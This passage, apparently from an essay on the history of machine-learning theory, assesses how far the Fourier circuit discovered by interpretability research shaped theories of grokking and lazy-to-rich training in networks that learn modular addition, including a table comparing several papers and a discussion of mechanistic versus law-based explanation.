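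The result about lazy networks could have been proved without knowing about the Fourier algorithm. The proof relies instead on the fact that relabeling the numbers makes no difference to the network. It extends to sums of m numbers, where a lazy network again needs a constant fraction of all possible examples.

Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem about rich training does rely on Fourier components, because it is useful only if some network with small weights can solve the task, and they build that network by hand from those components. They describe this construction as the main difficulty in that part of their argument.

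The theorem is useful here only because of the choice of the Fourier network, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. For the regression form of the task, the theorem roughly requires the number of examples to exceed (number of neurons × largest weight³)². The Fourier network has 8p neurons and no weight above 1, so about p² examples are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. A network that stores the whole table, with two neurons for each pair of inputs, would need far more. If its largest weight is R, its output for the right answer is 4R³, which must equal p, so R³ is p/4. With 2p² neurons, the product in the parentheses is p³/2, and the required number of examples grows as p⁶. Only p³ examples exist, so the theorem would still be true but would guarantee nothing about learning the task.

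The proof by Mohamadi and colleagues relies on the fact that waves can solve the task efficiently, which follows from trigonometric identities. The reverse engineering led them to this approach, but the proof would hold even if trained networks didn't use waves.

Pracher and colleagues go further in their theory of how the kernel changes under weight decay. They track the growth of a single wave, then look for waves in the kernels of trained networks. So by 2026, the equations of a theory of feature change included Fourier structure, although only as a simplification that suits this task.

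### The verdicts side by side

| Theory | Did the circuit prompt it? | Does it explain the circuit? | Is the circuit a premise? | Is the circuit a test bed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov, January 2023 | In part, as a claim to dispute | No, it gives a formula for similar weights | No | No, he compares networks with his own formula |
| Varma and colleagues, September 2023 | Probably | No | No | Yes, to select generalizing networks |
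| Kumar and colleagues, October 2023 | No sign of it | No | No | Only the transformer, without its waves |
| Morwani and colleagues, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues, November 2023 | No sign of it in the theorems | No | No | Only the task |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, 2024 | In part | No | Yes, for rich training, as a construction | Only the task |
| Kunin, He and Marchetti and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
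| Pracher and colleagues, 2026 | Unclear | In part | Yes, as a simplification | Yes, in the kernel |

The entries for prompting are the least certain, because researchers seldom write down why they chose a problem. Anyone can check a proof, so the entries for premises are the most certain.

### Could the lazy-to-rich account have come without the circuit?

There is a strong case that the theory is independent of the circuit, because all its ingredients existed by October 2022. Chizat and colleagues had shown that large starting weights make a network lazy, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had shown that they make networks grok on images. Together, these results give the core of the account without any modular arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues make this connection when they remark that the training of those large-weight networks resembles the transition to lazy training. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues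 had also linked grokking to representation learning before anyone published the circuit's algorithm.

Mohamadi and colleagues note that Li, Wang and Arora may have observed delayed generalization in simple linear networks even earlier, before the effect had a name. Two groups also arrived at a lazy-to-rich theory within two months of each other, which suggests that the idea was within reach.

The timing also fits the opposite story. Those two papers came 21 and 22 months after the first report of grokking, but only nine and ten months after the full analysis of the transformer. In between, Gromov wrote that very wide networks in the lazy regime do not grok modular tasks, and that grokking is probably closely connected to feature learning. Kumar and colleagues built on that paper, which also contains his formula for the Fourier weights. The lazy-to-rich account therefore drew partly on the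 work of someone who had studied the waves closely.

The circuit also gave grokking research a standard benchmark, which the theory of lazy training could not supply. Power and colleagues had used a two-layer transformer. Nanda and colleagues reduced it to one layer and removed the usual normalization so that they could read its weights. Kumar and colleagues call the result the classic setting for grokking. Gromov simplified the network further by removing attention, and Mohamadi and colleagues adopted his design for their proofs.

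The measurements also showed that features change while the loss on unseen pairs is flat. As Nanda and colleagues point out, this is evidence against Millidge's random-walk account, because the network makes steady progress toward the algorithm. Gromov also found that the concentration of his weights on single frequencies grew slowly from the start, sped up around the time of the jump, kept growing quickly after the network had reached 100% accuracy, and then levelled off. These observations lend credibility to accounts in which generalization is delayed until features change.

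The third contribution was a description of what the network has to learn. A kernel can show that features have changed without showing what they have become. In 2026, Jeong and colleagues calculated suitable features from a group's multiplication table alone, so mathematicians could in principle have predicted the waves, but by then researchers in the field already knew what to expect.

The general account very likely would have appeared without the circuit, and perhaps not much later, because neither its polynomial model nor its theorems about homogeneous networks depend on it. The version for modular addition depended on the circuit more. Researchers could still have proved that lazy networks fail at the task, but to prove that networks with small weights succeed, someone would first have had to think of building such a network from waves. Without knowing about the waves, researchers would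 also have had no reason to ask why they form.

### How others see the relation

Simon and colleagues give the most direct assessment. They write that much of the earlier theory relied on highly simplified descriptions of the data, which left a gap between its predictions and practice. Interpretability research, they argue, helps close this gap by giving theorists "concrete, well-defined targets". They compare interpretability to biology and their own field to physics, and expect discoveries in one to drive work in the other. They add that a theory of training could explain how training produces the mechanisms that interpretability researchers describe.

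Most of the 14 authors are theorists with an interest in a close alliance between the fields. They include Jacot, who co-introduced the neural tangent kernel, Bordelon, who worked on the lazy-to-rich paper with Kumar, and Michaud, who co-wrote both 2022 papers led by Liu. Even so, they do not trace every theory to interpretability. Their examples of its influence are Fourier features, the attention heads that help language models continue patterns from earlier in a text, and the way correlations in the data shape the geometry of features. They place the contrast between lazy and rich training among the simplifying limits that theorists use, as physicists do. For modular addition, this division matches the one that the proofs and experiments suggest.

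The philosophers Millière and Buckner, writing about language models, distinguish mechanistic explanations from covering-law explanations. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts and shows how they interact to produce a phenomenon, while a covering-law explanation shows that the phenomenon is an instance of a general regularity. The Fourier algorithm is a mechanistic explanation of how a trained network adds. The lazy-to-rich account is closer to a covering-law explanation, because it treats modular addition as one case of what happens when a network starts out lazy on a task that its initial features suit poorly.

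Millière and Buckner add that mechanistic explanations allow kinds of control that law-based ones do not. Grokking fits this only in part. Knowing which waves a network uses lets researchers delete its ability to add, or keep that ability and remove everything else. They can also lengthen or remove the delay by changing the output scale, but that method came from the theory of lazy training. Changing the output scale only partly meets the philosophers' own test for a cause, which requires holding everything else fixed, because it also changes how strongly weight decay acts on the network.

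A full explanation of the delay in the transformer would have to connect the two levels by deriving the growth of the waves from changes in the kernel. Simon and colleagues list the general form of this problem among their open questions. They ask how the features described in interpretability research relate to the picture of lazy and rich training, which they consider more precise but less meaningful to people.
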